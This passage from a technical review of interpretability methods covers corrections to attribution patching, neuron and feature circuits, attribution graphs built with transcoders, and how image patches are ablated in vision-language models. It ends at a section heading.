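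Many language models use smooth activation functions such as the SiLU, which computes $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. At $x = 1$ its output is 0.73 but its slope is 0.93, so the gradient overestimates the effect of setting $x$ to zero by 27%. RelP treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, which reduces the slope to 0.73 and makes the estimate exact. The estimate is approximate for other replacement values. For example, changing $x$ from 1 to −1 lowers the output by exactly 1, while RelP predicts a drop of 1.46 and the gradient predicts 1.86.

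Products cause double counting. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of an input of 3 that produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15. Their product is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. Gradient times input gives

$$3\times(4\times15 + 12\times5) = 360$$

because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and again through the key. Halving the gradient corrects this. But if a component affects only the query, the ordinary gradient is already right and halving makes the estimate half as large as it should be. Edin and colleagues accept that dividing by two is too coarse for components that contribute unequally to the two factors.

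The methods differ most in how they treat attention. Ali and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, so no credit reaches the queries that helped set them. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) splits the credit between the attention weights and the values, as *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains. It then passes the weights' share back through the softmax. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as ordinary gradient times input. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient of the softmax.

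| Operation | AttnLRP | RelP, as tested | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Gradient of a flatter softmax |
| Products in attention | Halved | Ordinary gradient | Halved |
| Products in gated MLPs | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Normalisation | Constant scale | Constant scale | Constant scale |
| Activation function | Output divided by input | Output divided by input | Ordinary gradient |

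To test RelP, its developers compared it and plain attribution patching with real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object sentences. This table gives the correlation with real patching, first for the plain method and then for RelP:

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
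| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the largest gains in MLP outputs. The residual-stream results are the closest parallel to ablating an image token. RelP improved the estimates there for every model, but in Qwen2 7B, the largest, a linear fit to RelP's scores still explains only about 30% of the variance in the real effects. The experiment covers one simple task, and correlations don't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

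RelP also found sparse feature circuits in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained on that model. These circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Why GIM suits sets of edges better than single heads

GIM addresses a kind of redundancy inside attention that Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If a researcher suppresses the first token's attention score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token and the output is still 1. Suppressing the first two tokens' scores moves the weight to the third token, and the output drops to 0.

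The gradient misses the importance of both scores. If $s_j$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, the gradient with respect to the score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

Tokens with the same value have the same $g$, so their terms cancel. Only tokens with different values contribute, and here the third token's weight is zero.

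GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. For example, weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The third token then has more influence on the gradient, which at least doubles. In Llama 3.2 1B, this brought the estimates closer to the effect of removing the two largest attention scores together. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset.

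Halving products contributed most to GIM's good results in at least one test, and the softmax change contributed least. The test scored the words of yes-or-no questions for Gemma 2 2B and measured comprehensiveness, which is higher when removing the top-scoring words has a larger effect on the answer. The full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the constant normalisation scale and 0.09 without halving products.

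GIM had the best average score in Edin and colleagues' main comparison on a benchmark that keeps high-scoring edges and replaces the rest. But when Zhang and Wang used GIM to estimate the effects of single attention heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task with GPT-2, GIM's error for the five most important heads was 55%, compared with 18% for plain attribution patching.

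These results are compatible because the tests use different interventions. The edge benchmark replaces many edges at once, often including both members of a redundant pair, so a good score should reflect their joint effect. When only one head is patched, the rest of the model can compensate. GIM leaves out some of that compensation by design, so it can overestimate the effect of patching one head.

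The choice of method also strongly affects which components appear important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with RelP on six tasks and five models. On the same examples, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.36. Of all the components in either method's circuit for a task, only 23% were in both. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

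### Adding curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the quadratic term from the error formula. With $\delta = a' - a$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, the corrected contribution is

$$\hat C_{\text{corrected}} = -\delta\cdot\nabla m(a) - \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

In the earlier example $m(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$, the linear estimate was 3 and the quadratic term is 0.5, so the corrected estimate is $3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. This is exact because $m$ has no terms beyond the quadratic.

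Calculating $H$ in full would be impractical. For a residual-stream vector of 2,560 numbers, it has about 6.6 million entries. The formula needs only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which takes two backward passes:

1. Compute the gradient $g = \nabla m(a)$ and keep a record of how it depends on $a$.
2. Multiply $g$ by $\delta$ to get a single number, and differentiate that number with respect to $a$. The result is $H\delta$.

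In the example, $\delta = -1$ and $g = 2 + a$, so $g\cdot\delta = -2 - a$. The derivative of this product with respect to $a$ is −1. Multiplying that by $\delta$ gives 1, and half of 1 is the correction, 0.5.

If the curvature changes along the way, a single correction can make the estimate worse. Suppose that moving a fraction $t$ of the way to the replacement value lowers the logit difference by $1 - e^{-3t}$. The full move lowers it by 0.95, but the initial slope is 3, so the linear estimate is 3. The quadratic correction subtracts 4.5 to give −1.5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the linear estimate.

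To avoid such overshoots, Zhang and Wang divide the move into $K$ equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

$$\hat C_K = -\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\frac{\delta}{K}\cdot\nabla m(a_k) + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^{\top}H(a_k)\,\delta\right],\qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

Five steps give 0.88 in the example, within 7% of the true value. For a smooth function, the upper limit on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

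Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads. This table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
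| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

The correction removed most of the error for GPT-2 and Llama on the indirect-object task. On Pythia, the changes in activation were too large for a single quadratic approximation, which overshot and more than doubled the error. Using five steps reduced the error to slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

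The gains on factual recall were small, so the initial curvature can't account for most of the error there. Taking more steps also helped little. On Gemma 2 2B, integrated gradients with 10 points on a separate path for each head had an error of 40.57%, almost the same as the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia's indirect-object task, integrated gradients had an error of 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. The output may change abruptly in a short part of the path that evenly spaced points miss. Something other than curvature, such as rounding, may also cause error.

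In a smaller test on Pythia 410M with 20 prompts, Zhang and Wang also tried their own version of AtP\*. The error for a typical head was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with AtP\*, 2.6% with GIM and 1.0% with the one-step correction. All the methods are much more accurate for typical heads than for the most important ones. For MLP neurons, patched before their activation function, the errors were 35.2%, 33.8%, 31.4% and 11.7%, in the same order.

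### A reliability score

The size of the correction also gives a warning that an estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the correction's size relative to the linear estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat C|}$$

A lower score is better. In the example with $m(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$, the score is 0.5/3, or about 0.17. A score near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate.

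On Pythia 410M, Zhang and Wang used a score threshold of 0.3 to detect estimates that were off by more than 50%. The threshold caught 89% of them but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. The score detected unreliable estimates much better when they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

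One success was the GPT-2 head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. One correction step raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The corrected value was still about half the true effect of 0.765, but a search that tested the top 20 heads would now include this head.

Computing the reliability score requires the same Hessian-vector product as a one-step correction, so anyone who has a component's score can correct its estimate with almost no extra computation. The score is more useful for deciding which components need several steps or a real ablation.

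Latent features seem to need less correction than heads. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Plain attribution patching already correlated with real patching at 0.9996 or higher, and the correction reduced the small remaining errors by more than 80%. This fits the expectation that the linear estimate works best when the change to the residual stream is small. Templeton and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.81 in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, although they set features to zero and used just two prompts.

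### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Patching one component takes a single forward pass and gives its exact effect, while the Hessian-vector product used in the curvature correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes and gives only an estimate. One product can cover all components at once, but each component's result then includes its interactions with all the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that these interactions can be much larger than the term the correction needs. For a typical head in Qwen3 8B, their combined size was 77 times the head's own curvature.

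In the same model, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, which they ran in batches. They therefore developed Guided-AP, which spends the computation on real patching and uses the results to correct the estimates for components it doesn't patch. With a budget of 256 measurements for one layer and one prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
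2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups and patch eight from each group.
3. Find the error of each of these 64 estimates and take the median.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Keep the exact effects of all 256 patched neurons and add the median error to every other estimate.

If $\mathcal S$ is the set of patched neurons and $\mathcal P$ the sample of 64, then

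$$\hat C_i^{\text{guided}} = \begin{cases} C_i & i\in\mathcal S\\[2pt] \hat C_i + \operatorname{median}_{j\in\mathcal P}\,(C_j-\hat C_j) & i\notin\mathcal S\end{cases}$$

The correction works when most of the errors have the same sign. If positive and negative errors were balanced, the median error would be near zero and the correction would have little effect. In Gemma 2 9B, at least three-quarters of the errors shared a sign in about half of the prompt-layer combinations.

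Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma 2 9B. These are the results for the indirect-object task, with the total error as a percentage of the total size of the true effects:

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Patching only the neurons with the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| Curvature correction, one step | 1.321% | 18.69 |
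| Curvature correction, five steps | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Patching every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

The five-step correction took longer than patching every neuron, even though it covered only 256 of them. It could reduce the total error only slightly, because most of the error was spread over the other 14,080 neurons. Guided-AP was more accurate because it corrected every neuron.

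Over 100 prompts per task, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement was mainly in the other neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead of from a representative sample, Guided-AP's error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on Gemma's indirect-object task.

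They also tested whether a component's error recurs across prompts. They measured the errors for some attention heads in two Qwen models on 50 prompts per task, then used each head's average error to correct its average estimated effect on 100 new prompts, without patching on those prompts. This reduced the error on factual recall by 75% to 79%. The curvature correction had helped little on factual recall, although that was in other models and by a different measure. Errors that many small steps can't remove may therefore still be consistent enough across prompts to correct with an average.

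But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5 7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and those errors may not have been typical. Measuring the errors also takes time, and they calculate that where the method helps, it makes up for that time only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For a question about one photograph, only the version that corrects a single prompt would be practical.

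### Neurons compared with latent features

Better attribution has also changed the comparison between neurons and latent features. Marks and colleagues had needed far fewer SAE features than neurons to account for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, so features seemed a much more compact way to describe the computation.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with two changes. An MLP computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce an output vector. Earlier studies had treated the entries of the output vector as the neurons. One change was to use the hidden activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

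When the researchers used integrated gradients with ten backward passes, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. RelP closed the gap with one backward pass. The researchers' version of RelP also held the attention weights constant. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four tasks and tested them on 40 new pairs.

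RelP helped much less with SAE features. It slightly improved circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. Much of the apparent advantage of features over neurons therefore came from comparing them with the wrong set of neurons and using a less accurate attribution method. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, so none of the attribution goes to an uninterpreted error term.

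A small circuit can still be hard to understand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora, Wu and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attributions and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. They sorted these into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, they could switch the answer from the capital to the state by changing a single neuron.

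The neurons that matter also vary a great deal from one input to the next. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives results for circuits made of the top-scoring 10% of neurons or components on each example. With RelP, neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 4.5% of each example's circuit, compared with 78.4% for whole attention heads and MLPs. A set of 200 neurons that works well on average over similar sentences may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons determined the answer for a particular sentence.

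## Attribution graphs: models rewritten so that contributions add up, from 2025

The corrections described so far improve the estimate without changing the model. Researchers have also built a substitute for the model in which contributions add up exactly on one prompt. The sums are exact only for the substitute, so the results still need checking against the original model.

### Building the replacement model

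Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. A transformer's MLPs, attention weights and normalisations are all nonlinear, so contributions don't simply add up as they pass through. To get around this, the researchers build what they call a local replacement model for each prompt:

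1. Replace every MLP with transcoder features.
2. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their values on the original run.
3. At each layer and token position, add back the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output, as a constant.

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many other researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer.

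On the original prompt, the local replacement model has exactly the same logits as the real model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold. The constants are correct only for this prompt, so the two models can diverge as soon as anything changes. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and gets worse further away.

An attribution graph describes how the local replacement model computes its output. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

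$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top} J\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s$ is the direction it writes and $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J$ carries a vector from the source to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, bypassing the MLPs. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to before $t$. If the source is a token or an error, its vector replaces $a_s d_s$.

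Apart from constant biases, the input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The feature's activation is $h_t$ if $h_t$ is above the threshold, and zero otherwise. The edges into a logit add up in the same way, so an edge into the logit difference is the edge into the target's logit minus the edge into the comparison token's logit.

Each edge is still a gradient times an activation, as in linear attribution. But the gradient is of the next feature rather than the output, so the graph shows the steps between input and output.

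### A graph with two image tokens

Suppose a model prefers "dog" to "cat" by a logit difference of 2.5, and one feature for dogs is active at the last position of the prompt. An attention head there gives a weight of 0.6 to image token 1, which covers the muzzle, and 0.2 to image token 2, which covers an ear. The remaining 0.2 goes to tokens that don't affect the feature. With invented numbers, the edges into the feature are:

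- token 1: $0.6 \times 5 = 3.0$
- token 2: $0.2 \times 4 = 0.8$
- error: $0.2$

The feature's input is 4.0. This is above its threshold of 1.5, so its activation is also 4.0. Its weight to the logit difference is 0.5, which makes that edge $4.0 \times 0.5 = 2.0$. Token 1 also has a direct edge of 0.3 to the logit difference, and a later error adds 0.2. Multiplying along each path gives the credit due to each source:

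| Source | Through the feature | Directly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image token 1 | 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Image token 2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Errors | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The totals add up exactly, but they don't necessarily match the effects of removal. Deleting token 1 in the local replacement model lowers the feature's input to 1.0, below the threshold. The feature switches off and the logit difference falls to 0.2, a drop of 2.3 instead of 1.8.

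In the original model, deleting token 1 also changes the attention weights. The softmax redistributes the missing 0.6 among the remaining tokens, which raises token 2's weight from 0.2 to 0.5. If nothing else changes, the feature's input is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.2 = 2.2$, and the logit difference is $2.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.3$. The true contribution of token 1 is therefore only 1.2.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important ones. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. If $M$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

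$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

In the example, token 1 has an influence of $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.12 = 0.72$ on the output, which equals its share of the credit, 1.8/2.5. These values are equal only because every edge is positive. Influence ignores signs, so a node that strongly favours the comparison token also has a high influence. With the default settings, this pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

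### Checks against the original model

The local replacement model matches the original model's output by design, so a fairer test runs the transcoders without the error terms or the fixed attention weights. In this test, the 10-million-feature transcoders for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest ones. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on different prompts, so the two results aren't comparable.

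Errors can also account for much of a graph. In one example, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens through features when the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, but only 37% when they used a separate one for each layer. The rest came from error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so a path can't be traced back past them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

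Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by intervening in the original models. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured how the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than activation strength or direct edges alone.

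These interventions kept the attention weights fixed, as the graph does, so they don't measure the full effect of removing a feature. Ameisen and colleagues point out that fixing the weights makes the direct effect of one feature on another almost certain to match the graph. The test is therefore informative mainly about effects further along the path.

When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions.

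The graphs still helped researchers form hypotheses about particular prompts. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit as if the model had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest. To get clear results, the researchers often had to push features to negative values instead of setting them to zero, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

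Later work casts doubt on the transcoders themselves. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares each transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces. The Jacobian contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input, so it determines how a small change in the layer's input affects its output. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3. A transcoder is trained to match the MLP's outputs, and two functions can have similar outputs on the training data but very different slopes.

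Nearly all of the agreement came from features that each closely copied a single MLP neuron. These made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of feature activations in that layer. On their own they matched the MLP's Jacobian as well as the full transcoder did, while the other features reached only about 0.05. The other features were also less likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained the transcoder from a different random start. These results fit Arora, Wu and colleagues' finding that circuits made of neurons can be about as compact as circuits made of features.

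Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes and mainly studied separate transcoders for each layer. They have preliminary evidence that the connections across layers in cross-layer transcoders are also unfaithful to the original model.

### What fixed attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly links the word "Sally" in the prompt directly to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another.

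The omission matters even more for questions about images, because in Gemma 3 a question that follows the image determines, largely through attention, which image tokens affect the answer. The graph can show that the muzzle supported "dog", but not how the question caused the model to attend to the muzzle.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If an SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

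$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\,f_j(x_k)\,\big(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

For example, if a query feature has an activation of 2, a key feature has an activation of 3 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph. Together, the two calculations show which heads carried the information and which pairs of features directed those heads' attention.

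For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copied the name gave "Sally" a high attention score partly because a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle was active there. Suppressing this feature in the attention scores of 3% to 10% of the model's heads stopped the copying, and the model gave typical names for aunts instead. When the researchers fixed the attention weights of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that the other heads compensate when their attention weights are not fixed, like the backup name movers in GPT-2.

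The method also revealed mechanisms the researchers hadn't expected. When they asked whether a banana is yellow, the model seemed to answer without first working out the banana's colour and then comparing it with "yellow". Some heads responded when the colour and the object matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

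The decomposition covers the attention scores, not the weights that the softmax computes from them. A token can receive a high weight because the other tokens have low scores, and finding these cases still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream, because the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The resulting method explains attention, but its edges through MLPs are gradient estimates again, so contributions no longer add up exactly.

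Another approach is to simplify attention by further training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs accounted for 90% of an edge's attribution in a model with sparse attention than in ordinary GPT-2. The explanation applies to the retrained model, which may work differently from the original.

### Circuits in Gemma 3 4B

Yang and colleagues extended attribution graphs to images. For each of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, they trained a transcoder with about 164,000 features, allowing 48 to be active at a time. The training data contained 144,000 text passages, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions. Transcoders trained on this mixture explained more of the variance than those trained on text alone, when each was tested on the type of data it was trained on. The gap was largest in the middle layers.

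The image tokens enter the graph as sources, alongside the text tokens. The vision encoder is outside the graph, so the edges can show contributions from each of the 256 image tokens but not from particular patches. The researchers map the image region behind each token using attention rollout, limited to the encoder's most focused heads. These maps don't depend on the question or on the feature being studied. They help people label features but don't show how much each region contributed to the answer, and Yang and colleagues found that they sometimes missed the relevant region.

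Computing a graph for a simple question about an image took 20 minutes on one H100 GPU. For text, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports times from a few seconds to a minute or two, depending on model size. Finding the images and passages that activate the features in a single graph took another 20 GPU-hours. People then labelled the features and grouped those with similar roles. For a photograph of a sea otter, the labels became clearer after the researchers added 30 more pictures of sea otters to the search.

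When the model was given a picture of Mars and the prompt "This is the planet", visual features for planets led to more specific ones and finally to a feature that responded to both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. The researchers then suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those for Earth. Later features and the output changed to match Earth.

Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the replacement model, which has transcoders in place of MLPs. The Mars experiment therefore shows that the graph describes this model, but not that the original Gemma 3 would respond the same way. Yang and colleagues also judged the results qualitatively. Confirming the circuit would require making the same changes in the original model and measuring the logit difference between "Mars" and "Earth".

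Damianos and colleagues, who also used transcoder scores to choose image patches for ablation, tested whether the structure of a graph could reveal a hallucination. They calculated five statistics, such as average path length, from the graphs of 150 answers by Gemma 3 4B, 100 of them hallucinated. A classifier based on these statistics had an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it detected hallucinations better than chance but not reliably.

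### The hand with six fingers

Yang and colleagues also examined a common error by giving Gemma 3 4B a picture of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The model answered 5, and its logit for "6" was no higher than its logits for unrelated digits such as 1 and 7.

In the graph, Yang and colleagues found a direct path from the image tokens, through features associated with the number five, to the output "5". They found no feature for the number six or for six objects. One of the features on the path represented the appearance of a hand together with the number five. The model apparently associated hands with five instead of counting the fingers. For a different picture, they had found features that responded to groups of three objects, so the language model can represent some counts. They suspect that the vision encoder didn't represent the sixth finger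 clearly enough, or that the language model ignored it.

The path to "5" is better evidence than the absence of a feature for six. The graph shows only active features, so it can't distinguish a feature that doesn't exist from one that other features have suppressed. Yang and colleagues describe visual features for "6" as suppressed in their main text. The transcoders may also have failed to learn a feature for six, in which case any information about the sixth finger would be in the error nodes. Comparing the image tokens for the same hand with and without the extra finger could help to settle the question. If they barely differed, the encoder would probably be at fault.

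### The residual replacement model for vision transformers

Replacing every MLP is also difficult in vision transformers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late MLPs, but its performance fell when they replaced the MLPs at every layer and token.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream. They connect features in neighbouring layers without modelling the attention and MLP sublayers between them. Despite the name, their residual replacement model doesn't make contributions add up exactly. It estimates each edge with attribution patching, using the feature's median activation as the replacement value:

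$$\hat C_{u\to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

Here $u$ is the earlier feature, $d$ the later one, $u'$ the median of $u$, and $m$ the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes. The method averages each feature over all the image tokens to keep the graph small. This makes the computation about 200 times faster, but the graph no longer shows where in the image a feature was active.

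They tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet pictures by keeping the chosen features, setting the others to their medians and measuring how much of $m$ remained. The percentages are averages over circuits of different sizes, with each value limited to between 0 and 100%:

| How the features were chosen | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Total effect, plain gradient | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
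| Edges to features already chosen, plain gradient | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Edges to features already chosen, corrected gradient | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The corrected gradient removes or rescales some paths in the backward pass, and it accounts for most of the improvement in all three models. High faithfulness shows that the chosen features are nearly enough to preserve the model's preference for the class, but it doesn't confirm the individual edges. Kim and colleagues therefore ablated the chosen features in one layer and measured the change in the activations of the chosen features in later layers. Those activations fell by about 54% on average, compared with 40% to 47% for circuits found with the plain gradient and total effects.

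The graphs also helped correct a classifier's mistakes. ImageNet photographs of freight cars often include graffiti, and in the graph for one such picture, a graffiti feature supported the class "freight car". For seven classes with this problem, the researchers ablated one misleading feature found from a single image. The classifier became better at distinguishing real examples from pictures that contained only the misleading cue, with the AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904. Its overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

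## What it means to remove an image patch, 2022 to 2026

Swapping "Mary" for "John" still leaves a normal sentence, but an image patch has no such obvious substitute. The choice of replacement affects both the patch's measured contribution and the linear estimate of that contribution.

Each of the common replacements tests something slightly different:

| Replacement | Question it answers: how does the answer change if... | How it can mislead |
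|---|---|---|
| Black | the square turns black? | The black square is itself visible content, and parts that were already black score zero |
| Mean colour | the square keeps only an average colour? | The flat square has visible edges, and its colour may still be a clue |
| Blur | the square loses its fine detail? | The object may still be recognisable |
| Noise | the square turns to static? | Static is unlike the training pictures and can change the answer by itself |
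| Zero vector | the token's vector becomes all zeros? | Other tokens still attend to it |
| Dropped token | the model receives one token fewer? | Other tokens may hold the same information |
| Matched picture | one chosen property changes? | Whatever the two pictures share gets no credit |

A black patch is often different from a patch of zeros, because many models rescale pixel values so that 0 stands for a mid-grey or an average colour and black becomes a negative number.

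### Black squares and static

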